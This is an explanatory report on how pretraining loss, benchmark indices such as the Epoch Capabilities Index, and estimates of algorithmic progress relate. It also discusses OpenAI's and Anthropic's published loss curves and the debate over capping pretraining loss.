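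This also lets us compare model families. If a model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP does as well on a task as a Llama 2 model would with 10²⁴ FLOP, its "Llama-2-equivalent" compute is 10²⁴ FLOP. The ratio of the two, 5, is its compute-equivalent gain over Llama 2 for that task.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and predicted the other 30. On tasks that earlier work had called emergent, their predictions were much more accurate than those based on training compute. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results. In a separate test on AI agent tasks, they predicted GPT-4's score from weaker models.

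A forecaster can't use this curve alone for a model that doesn't exist yet, because it requires that model's scores on easier tests. Estimating those scores in advance requires the family's θ and ν, which change with a new recipe. The shared curve also depends on how developers use the models. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for GSM8K with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and the curve with chain-of-thought gave much more weight to general knowledge and programming. Their models predate heavy reinforcement learning, which could change the relation between easy and hard tests again.

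### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) goes further and reduces each model to a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method, which Epoch AI compares to chess ratings, where players and puzzles can share one scale. Every model m has a capability M, and every benchmark has a difficulty H and a slope s. The predicted score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s × (M − H)))

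A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 88% for GPT-5 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce 1,324 published scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without sharing a benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect them. The formula would fit equally well if all capabilities and difficulties rose by the same amount, or if the whole scale stretched and the slopes changed to match, so the method fixes WinoGrande's difficulty and slope. The ECI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points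 and GPT-5 has 150, which makes one unit on the original scale about 24 points. The fit uses neither compute nor release dates, so any trend in the index comes from the scores.

The ECI is a single number, so it doesn't show some of the ways models specialise. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Many of the published scores also come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models, so the ECI describes a finished system under particular test conditions.

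### A sixfold gain at fixed capability

The same work uses these capabilities to estimate how fast training became more efficient. It assumes capability equals k × ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Within one model family, b should stay constant, so the slope of capability against ln F gives k. Three generations of Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

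The uncertainty is large, and most of it comes from k. The first two Llama generations imply gains of 5x and 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20x. Across all three, the intervals run from 1x to 50x. Epoch AI's September 2026 scores show the same disagreement. Going from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 70-billion one multiplies compute by ten and adds 15 points. Going from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to the 405-billion one multiplies compute by about 53 but adds less than 14 points, or roughly 8 points for each factor of ten. Accepting the Llama 3.1 figure means attributing much more of the industry's progress to better methods.

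The sixfold rate is consistent with the earlier 2.8x because it covers more kinds of improvement. Ho and colleagues estimated how much less compute a base model needs each year to reach the same loss, which concerns only f. The sixfold estimate is for the compute a released system needs to reach the same capability, so it includes every improvement in f as well as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, scaffolding and longer reasoning. The ratio of the two rates, about 2x a year, is a poor estimate of what these later stages contributed, because the periods differ and the intervals overlap.

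### Faster growth since 2024

The ECI of the best available model has risen faster since 2024. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that two connected straight lines fit the scores of record-setting models better than one. The slope was about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Resampling the data gave a speed-up of between 1.3x and 3.1x. The comparison did not include a smoothly accelerating curve.

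Epoch AI dated this break to before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and its 90% interval ended in August. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because the method required the two lines to meet and so could not represent a sudden jump. A later analysis by Epoch AI fitted reasoning and other models separately. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others 6, and in September 2024 the reasoning line was almost 5 points higher. Extended backwards, it crosses the other line in about February 2024. If scores jumped in September and then grew faster, fitting connected lines would therefore date the break too early.

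Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on several measures of progress, and separate lines also gave the best predictions there, though some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The acceleration is clearest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress on tasks without such checks may have sped up less.

The difference between 6 and 14 points a year can't be attributed to reasoning training alone. Epoch AI counts almost every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also includes any pretraining improvements over that period. Two DeepSeek models in the same data allow a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as the original V3, so the two have the same pretraining loss. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 a month later, so post-training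 and longer reasoning together added 6.6 points in this case.

### Adding loss to the regression

Ivanov extended this comparison to many models by measuring the loss of each base model. This is possible with open-weight models because anyone can run them on any text. The sample was every reasoning model with an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on the machine. That left 19 models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released over 18 months. Ivanov measured perplexity on nine datasets grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous text, all of it newer than the models' training data, and corrected for the tokenizers. The regression was

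ECI = a − b × L + c × t

where L is the base model's log-perplexity and t is the release date of the finished model. The constant c is the yearly rise in score at a fixed loss, and therefore measures how fast g moves upwards. This is the 6.9 points a year given earlier, and its 95% interval is 4.8 to 9.0. The formula explained most of the variation in scores, with an R² of 0.90.

Dividing 6.9 by 13.3, the yearly trend of record-setting open-weight models, gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The result was nearly the same whether the text was code or web pages. It changed more when the sample was restricted to one developer, but 52% stayed within the error range. This is only mildly reassuring, because a subset of a sample of 19 has a wide error range.

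The interval covers random error but not several possible biases. Perplexity on a text sample is a rough measure of the part of the loss that matters for benchmarks. Measurement error in a predictor usually shrinks its estimated effect, and because newer models also tend to have lower loss, the regression then attributes some of the effect of loss to the date. Suppose (with invented numbers) that falling loss adds 6 points a year and other improvements add 7. If noise shrinks the estimated effect of loss by a third, the regression attributes 4 points to loss and 9 to the date. The true share of progress that comes from improvements at fixed loss could therefore be below half.

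The date also reflects changes other than post-training. Some of the 6.9 points may come from newer pretraining data, including the practice tasks that developers now add to it. This distinction matters for estimating what reinforcement learning contributes, but not for checking whether an old g still works.

Another problem is that the regression adds the same 6.9 points a year to every model, whatever its loss. In the chess experiments described earlier, better-pretrained models gained more from each increase in reinforcement learning. If the same is true of ordinary language models, post-training would improve a base model with a fixed loss more slowly over time, and part of the 6.9 points would depend on base models continuing to improve. The calculation also divides a rate estimated from all 19 models by a rate for record-setting models only, and small models may have improved at a different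 pace from the largest.

Applying the result to closed models requires further assumptions. Open-weight developers can train on the output of stronger closed models, which may raise their models' scores at a given loss in a way that the leading companies cannot copy, but the leading companies can spend far more on reinforcement learning. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply to closed models, especially if a cap on loss made post-training and run-time compute the only ways to improve. Companies would then move people and chips to those areas, and the data don't show how much faster g would rise.

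### The dispute over yearly rates

Published estimates of how fast AI methods improve range from about 1.3x to 60x a year. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It estimates catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, it finds the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line to their compute over time. A weighted average of the slopes gives about 60x a year for 2023 to 2025, and the median gives 16x. The post's final forecast is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

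The slopes at individual scores varied from about 2x to 30,000x a year, which led one critic to call the method unreliable. The critic also suspected that two models with unusually large training budgets, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. Without them, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so they were not the main cause. A more basic concern is that the method always selects the model with the lowest estimated compute. These estimates contain errors, so the lowest one tends to fall as more models come out, even if nothing improves.

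Matching an existing model is also easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train on that model's answers, and the estimate doesn't count the compute used to train the original. Longer reasoning similarly reduces the training compute needed, but it uses more compute at run time, which the estimate leaves out. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. An improvement of that size would account for much of a 16x gain in one year, but it would not recur every year.

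*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, is much more sceptical of claims of exponential progress. It estimates that changes to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably improved efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. It attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, to longer context windows and to kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, that it doesn't count as efficiency gains. Its author has no experience of training language models and presents these numbers as impressions.

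The post also objects to an estimate of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Engineers then bring the share back to 60%. Counting their work as a 1.5x gain in methods while also counting the new chips at 60% use would count the same improvement twice.

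As a check, the post considers nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's benchmark results for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. The post suggests splitting this 600x saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from the learning method, 2.5x from fitting the software to the chips and 8x from better data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100x in seven years, or 1.9x a year. The split is a guess, but the total saving is measured at a fixed score. The yearly rate is well below those for frontier models. One possible reason is that a model as small as GPT-2 gains little from reasoning training.

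Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) separates progress that shows up in loss from progress that doesn't. This is much the same as the division between f and g, and longer context is among the changes that can raise scores without lowering loss. Its guess is that progress in loss alone had recently been somewhat slower than 3x a year, because companies had shifted their attention elsewhere, and that total progress was about 4.5x. These figures are judgements based on looking at recent models, not regression results.

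| Source | What stays fixed | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss | 2012–2023 | 2.8x (1.8x to 5.3x) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, compared with an LSTM | 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Performance, counting only core methods | 2018–2026 | About 1.3x |
| Redwood Research | Performance on useful tasks | About 2023–2025 | 4.5x |
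| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability at the frontier | Up to 2025 | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| MIRI | Capability when catching up | 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |

Much of the disagreement arises because the lower figures describe loss or core methods, while the higher ones describe finished systems. The remaining dispute is about how much the stages after pretraining add. Redwood Research's two figures imply about 1.5x a year from improvements that don't lower loss, or somewhat more if progress in loss has slowed. Ivanov's 6.9 points a year imply a larger effect, equivalent to about 2.8x as much compute at the rate at which extra compute raised the scores of Llama 2 models, or about 7.5x at the Llama 3.1 rate.

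Some of that gap could be a real change. Redwood Research published its estimate in May 2025, and most of Ivanov's 18 months came later, when companies were spending more on reinforcement learning. The biases in the date term could also explain some of it. If both the 2.8x pretraining rate and Ivanov's estimate hold for recent open models, the combined gain would be roughly 8x to 21x a year, which reaches MIRI's lower figure but not its higher one.

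## The loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Ivanov could measure loss only for models that anyone can download. Companies that keep their models private rarely publish such figures, but Jakub Pachocki released OpenAI's loss curve on 22 November 2026, and Jared Kaplan replied with Anthropic's on 4 December. Both were writing about whether AI companies should agree to limit how far pretraining loss may fall. Their figures also show how loss and capability have moved relative to each other at two leading companies.

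### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI has tracked pretraining loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured loss on code from its own codebase that is excluded from the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short summary of Pachocki's essay, gives the main values. For each loss L, the table adds the perplexity, e^L, and the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct token, e^(−L).

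| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model with major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

A difference of 0.15 per token compounds over a passage. For a typical 100-token stretch of the test code, the model with a loss of 0.76 assigns a probability about 3 million times (e^(0.15 × 100)) as high as GPT-4 does.

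The loss fell unevenly. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although the models are almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model has a lower loss still. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

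The curve doesn't quite prove that, because it plots loss against date, not compute. A developer who finds a better optimizer can use it to lower the loss or to reach the old loss with less compute. A company that wants a cheaper product, or wants to use more compute for reinforcement learning and long answers, may well prefer to save compute on pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining could therefore have become much more efficient during the years when its loss barely moved. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show whether it did.

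The recent fall is also hard to convert into compute, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the loss floor for this code, and OpenAI may not know it either. If the reducible loss is inversely proportional to the 0.15 power of compute, as in the Chinchilla fit, going from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 21 if the floor is 0.50, or by about 310 if it is 0.65.

### Equal loss and unequal capability

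Kaplan presented losses alongside scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the online note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic uses Epoch AI's statistical method but combines internal and external benchmarks, and a model needs results on only some of them to get a score.

GPT-4o and o1 are the most useful pair to compare. The Rupture Brief reports a loss of about 0.904 for both, but scores on Anthropic's index of 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. Better text prediction cannot explain the 15.5-point gap, so the gap has to come from what OpenAI did after pretraining and from the longer reasoning that o1 writes before it answers. If Anthropic's points are about the same size as Epoch AI's, the gap equals roughly a year of progress by the best models at the pace since 2024. It is more than twice the 6.6 points between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which also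 share a base model.

A forecaster who fitted g to models up to GPT-4o and then predicted o1's loss perfectly would still have underestimated o1's score by more than 15 points. The hypothetical fine-tuning example earlier produced the same error. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so the shift could be a different size for another base model or developer. It also does not separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers.

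OpenAI then took the same approach further with o3, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold. OpenAI (2025) also reported a tenfold increase in run-time reasoning and clear gains in performance. It used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to search the web or run code as well. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, in the middle of the long flat stretch of its loss curve.

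Kaplan's general conclusion is that large-scale reinforcement learning has greatly increased capability but barely changed loss. Loss therefore misses much of what makes current models capable, according to the summary of the argument in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool and says that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which is the first half of the chain.

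### A break in the loss but not in the scores

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the loss would have fallen by less than 0.02 in the nine months from February to November, rather than by about 0.12.

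The factor of seven is imprecise, and Techkoll gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. This is partly because the decline in the slow period was not really steady. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year, so the first line averages one sharp early drop and a long plateau. A fit that started with GPT-4 would probably find a flatter first line and a larger acceleration. The later slope rests on less than a year of models. Two lines that have to meet cannot represent a sudden jump, a problem that also affected Epoch AI's dating of the acceleration in its index.

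Forecasts depend heavily on which slope is used. At the recent pace, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the earlier pace, those declines would take 2.7 and 3.6 years.

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026. If lower loss reliably meant higher scores, both should also have turned upwards then. METR expected something like that upturn, since it thinks log-perplexity probably tracks at least some aspects of intelligence.

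The indices had accelerated earlier, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Besides the April 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* cites a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later posts), the blogger nostalgebraist splits the Epoch index by company and finds that OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. The blogger suggests that both companies may have had the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's coming a year later.

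There are therefore two things to explain: why OpenAI's loss began to fall so quickly, and why the scores did not respond.

### Why the loss fell faster

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had built up improvements it could not yet use at scale. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Once OpenAI solved its problems with large training runs, gw argues, it could apply all these improvements at once and use the chips it had accumulated. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. That date matches the break in METR's plot. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough for another very large run, since outside estimates put such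 runs at three to four months. gw considers this the default explanation, though not a certain one, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The curve offers some support for this. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, so the first part of the 2026 improvement only brought OpenAI's newer models back to a level it had already reached with a larger model. If the backlog explains the whole break, the average rate over the entire period is the best guide to future progress. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and late 2026, when loss reached 0.76, it fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the recent pace. At that rate, reaching 0.70 would take about another year and a half.

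Anthropic's curve is some evidence against a cause purely internal to OpenAI. METR's updated analysis found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This suggests that something common to both companies, such as more chips or better pretraining methods, contributed alongside OpenAI's backlog. Pachocki regards progress on training better predictors as the key to understanding advances in AI, and the essay raises the possibility of a similar burst of fundamental pretraining advances as soon as 2027. If that happened, it would be much harder to treat 2026 as a one-time correction.

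A change in the training data could also lower this loss. Both companies test on their own code, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mixture as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. As an invented example, if training on too little code added 0.25 to the loss on OpenAI's code, and this part fell in inverse proportion to the 0.3 power of the amount of code, doubling the code in the mixture would lower the loss by about 0.05. That is two fifths of the fall in those nine months, and the model would be no better at predicting other text.

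This explanation would also account for the lack of a break in the indices, since many of their benchmarks do not involve programming. It also fits the earlier experiments in which switching the test text from web text to code made one training dataset look much better or worse than another. But the mixture would have had to change substantially in early 2026 and then keep changing, and nobody has published evidence that it did. OpenAI could check by measuring the same 13 models' loss on ordinary prose, books or scientific papers. If the break disappeared there, the code share would be the likely cause. In Ivanov's sample of open-weight models, code and web pages gave nearly the same estimate, which is weak evidence against a large effect of this kind.

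Tokenizers are a less likely cause of the break, but they may have exaggerated it. OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o, but that change came in 2024, too early to produce a break in 2026. The new vocabulary is about twice as large, which usually means fewer tokens and a higher loss per token. If GPT-4o's tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for this code (an invented figure), its loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 under the old tokenizer. The improvement over GPT-4 would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. That correction would make the earlier decline steeper and reduce METR's factor of seven to roughly four.

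The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. A small sample matters little when comparing models on the same text, because an unusually easy or hard passage shifts all their losses in the same direction. But a small sample is more vulnerable to leaks. If near-copies of a few files entered the training data of later models, for example through public code written in the same style and with the same libraries, those models' losses would fall for reasons that have little to do with general ability.

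A backlog of real improvements, more code in the training data and an uncorrected tokenizer could all have contributed to the fall, but OpenAI's published curve doesn't show how much of it is due to each.

### Why the scores did not follow

On 5 December, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the mismatch in a note that METR labels as unfinished and less reviewed than its research reports. As Techkoll describes their hypothesis, models differ both in how well they predict a single token, which log-perplexity measures, and in how effectively they use many output tokens to work towards an answer. Both capability indices let models write as much as they need, so improving either ability can raise a score. The balance between these two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

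On this account, OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of long reasoning, and falling loss took over as a source of progress in 2026. An index that adds both kinds of gain could rise at the same pace throughout.

For the index to keep rising at the same rate, slower progress from everything else has to offset the faster fall in loss. If an index rises by 14 points a year both before and after the break, and falling loss supplied 1.5 of those points at the old pace, then at 7.1 times the pace it supplies about 10.7. The contribution from everything else therefore has to drop from 12.5 points to 3.3 just as the loss starts falling faster. That would be a strange coincidence if the two changes were unrelated. It would be less strange if OpenAI had moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining, because that one decision would slow progress from reinforcement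 learning and speed up progress from pretraining.

No such coincidence is needed if loss on OpenAI's code has little effect on the index. If falling loss added only 0.3 points a year before the break, it would add about 2.1 afterwards, and an increase of 1.8 points a year could easily go unnoticed in less than a year of noisy scores. Ivanov's results make such a small contribution doubtful for open models, where falling loss appeared to account for almost half of the yearly gain. However, that estimate comes from different companies and different text.

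The benefits of better pretraining may also take time to appear in the scores. In the chess experiments, models with better pretraining gained more from each increase in reinforcement learning, but a company that has just produced a much better base model may need several months to work out how to train it further. If so, the indices will turn upwards later, and scores should accelerate in 2027 even if the loss stops falling. The METR hypothesis does not depend on this prediction.

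An index that follows the best model from any company could also hide an acceleration at OpenAI, because faster progress at a company in second place doesn't change the index until that company overtakes the leader. nostalgebraist's breakdown shows that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI alone, and that Anthropic has since caught up and taken the lead. Comparing each company's losses with its own models' scores would avoid the problem, but each comparison would include few models.

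None of these explanations relies on a single fixed g to convert OpenAI's loss into a capability score. They differ on whether the extra pretraining progress is real, and on whether its benefits have already arrived or are still to come.

### Pachocki's case for limiting loss

Pachocki published the figures to propose limits. AI developers would agree not to cross certain levels of perplexity and other measurements until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. "We must establish a stopping point," Pachocki says in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* that The Rupture Brief quotes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports common limits and notes that AI companies have already agreed, in an accord with the White House, to establish safety standards.

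Pachocki's argument starts from the premise that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and later methods harness it. If that is right, a limit on loss acts on the source of the risk. It also covers more than a limit on training compute would. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could keep lowering its loss by finding better architectures, optimizers and data, whereas under a cap on loss those improvements would only lower its training bill. In Mowshowitz's collection of reactions, a METR employee who writes under the name Tenobrus, speaking personally, says that a compute limit misses gains in compute efficiency, which seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR also calls perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

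Pachocki is open about the weaknesses. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four that the essay acknowledges:

- Losses are difficult to compare across companies.
- A given loss does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability that an evaluator could test for.
- The measure leaves out advances made after pretraining.
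- The loss floor is unknown.

It is hard to choose a number because loss values are not linked to particular abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss on OpenAI's vertical axis. OpenAI could connect a loss of 0.76 with major mathematical results only after a model had produced them. Pachocki's expectation for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 likewise links loss to abilities without a fitted curve that others could check.

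### Kaplan's objections and the replies

Kaplan also wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The most serious is that a cap on pretraining would lead companies to put their effort into reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". A cap would leave considerable room for this, since a limit just below 0.904 would have allowed both GPT-4o and o1.

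OpenAI's loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, so the period resembles an experiment with a loss cap near 0.9. Even so, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster during those years. A loss limit set in 2023 would probably not have prevented companies from developing reasoning models. It might have slowed other companies whose losses were still falling, and nobody knows whether reinforcement learning could have kept producing gains of that size from the same base models indefinitely.

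Pachocki's proposal mentions "other measurements", so Kaplan's objection applies fully only to a cap on loss alone. Larsen and colleagues examine a simple cap, under which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and accept that it is incomplete. They think today's base models may be good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. But they see this as a reason to add further limits, which they expect to be easier once there is an agreed standard on loss.

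Kaplan also objects that the companies' losses are not comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a single test set for all the companies. The comparison would need a measure like bits per byte to account for different tokenizers, and even that correction is imperfect. Mowshowitz considers comparing companies less urgent and is at first more interested in how each company's loss changes from one model to the next. These changes can reveal an acceleration, but not whether two companies have reached the same limit.

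Gaming is a harder problem, because a cap reverses the usual incentive. Companies normally want their models to score well on a test, but a company near a loss limit would benefit from a model that looks worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter. A subtler change could also raise the measured loss. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a billion to a symbol that makes up three of every thousand tokens. Each of those tokens then adds about 20.7 to the total instead of roughly 0.7, and the average rises to 0.76.

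An auditor who looked at the losses of individual tokens would notice this trick at once. Larsen and colleagues also raise less clear cases, in which a company changes its tokenizer in an unusual way, trains on data that damages perplexity in a way that is hard to reverse, or stops training its models to predict one token at a time. A model trained to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing passages, may have a worse ordinary loss for legitimate reasons. Zeng and colleagues found this mismatch in the 50 variants they fine-tuned, where ordinary perplexity did worse than chance at ranking models with different training objectives. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train a suspicious model further to bring out hidden abilities.

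Larsen and colleagues add an objection that Pachocki's list omits. A cap on loss does not stop researchers from finding better pretraining methods, so unused improvements would accumulate. If methods kept improving at the 2.8x a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, a two-year cap would leave an unused efficiency gain of nearly 8x. A rival could steal it, and a company that broke the agreement could use it all at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well. They still consider the cap worthwhile on its own, because the accumulated methods leave things worse overall only if the later rush does more harm than the delay did good, and because companies might lift the limit gradually or never.

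Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to The Rupture Brief, neither their essay nor Pachocki's provides for outside verification. Kaplan's post does, through evaluators embedded in the companies and independent testers. It also suggests that scrutiny from regulators might deter companies from manipulating the figure.

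## How forecasts built on the chain have fared

Nobody can check Pachocki's expectation about a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 until a model reaches that range. Earlier forecasts were about particular benchmarks, and results from later models have shown how accurate those forecasts were. The strictest test is a prediction recorded before the result existed. A backtest is a weaker test, in which the forecaster fits curves to older or smaller models and predicts the scores of newer or larger ones that already exist.

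### Extrapolating from GPT-3

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave benchmark results for eight models of different sizes. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) used these results to fit the whole chain. It grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and the best achievable result as 1, and plotted them against each model's loss on held-out text. It then fitted S-curves to these points to serve as g, and used Kaplan's formulas to calculate the compute needed for each lower loss.

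Finnveden plotted scores against loss instead of model size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens. That is far more than the small models needed, so they were unusually good for their size, and a trend based on size would have understated the benefit of a larger model. Finnveden's "crucial assumption" was that two GPT-like models with equal loss do equally well on benchmarks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little. Du and colleagues later found that this holds among models trained with the same recipe.

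Finnveden forecast that scores close to the maximum would require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and would more likely than not be within reach with 100,000 to a million times as much. Finnveden added that better methods might make training 10 to 100 times more efficient within five years, but the curves did not include this.

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, provided the first check in 2022. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden found its average score right on the trend. Its scores on common-sense and reading tests were also on trend. Its score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, was above the trend, while its scores on question answering, sentence completion and pronoun puzzles were below it. The agreement on the average is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google had not published PaLM's loss. Finnveden estimated it from the model's size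 and data, so an error in f could have cancelled an error in g. Google also claimed to have improved its methods since GPT-3, which should have put PaLM above the trend.

### Predicting GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that OpenAI made shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any of the run's results. OpenAI fitted a power law with a loss floor to models built in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI reports high accuracy but gives no figure for the error.

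The second forecast skipped the loss and went straight from compute to HumanEval, the set of short programming problems. OpenAI fitted

−(average of ln p) = a × C^(−k)

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where p is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. This average is not the benchmark score. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its average success rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean, 30%. Raising the second rate to 20% lifts the ordinary average by 5 points and the geometric mean by 12. The formula therefore gives a lot of weight to hard problems, on which small models show some progress long before it affects the score.

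OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, using the smaller models' results. It recorded its predictions before training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four of the others were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI also reports that, among its earlier models, larger ones did worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect. GPT-4 reversed that trend, which a curve fitted to the smaller models' results would not have predicted.

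*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) adds a floor to the HumanEval formula and extends it to cover several attempts per problem. On GSM8K, the exponent rose from 0.12 to 0.38 as the number of attempts increased. Ten times as much compute would remove 24% of the reducible part of the negative log success rate at the lower exponent and 58% at the higher one. A curve fitted for one number of attempts therefore cannot predict results for another, even for the same models.

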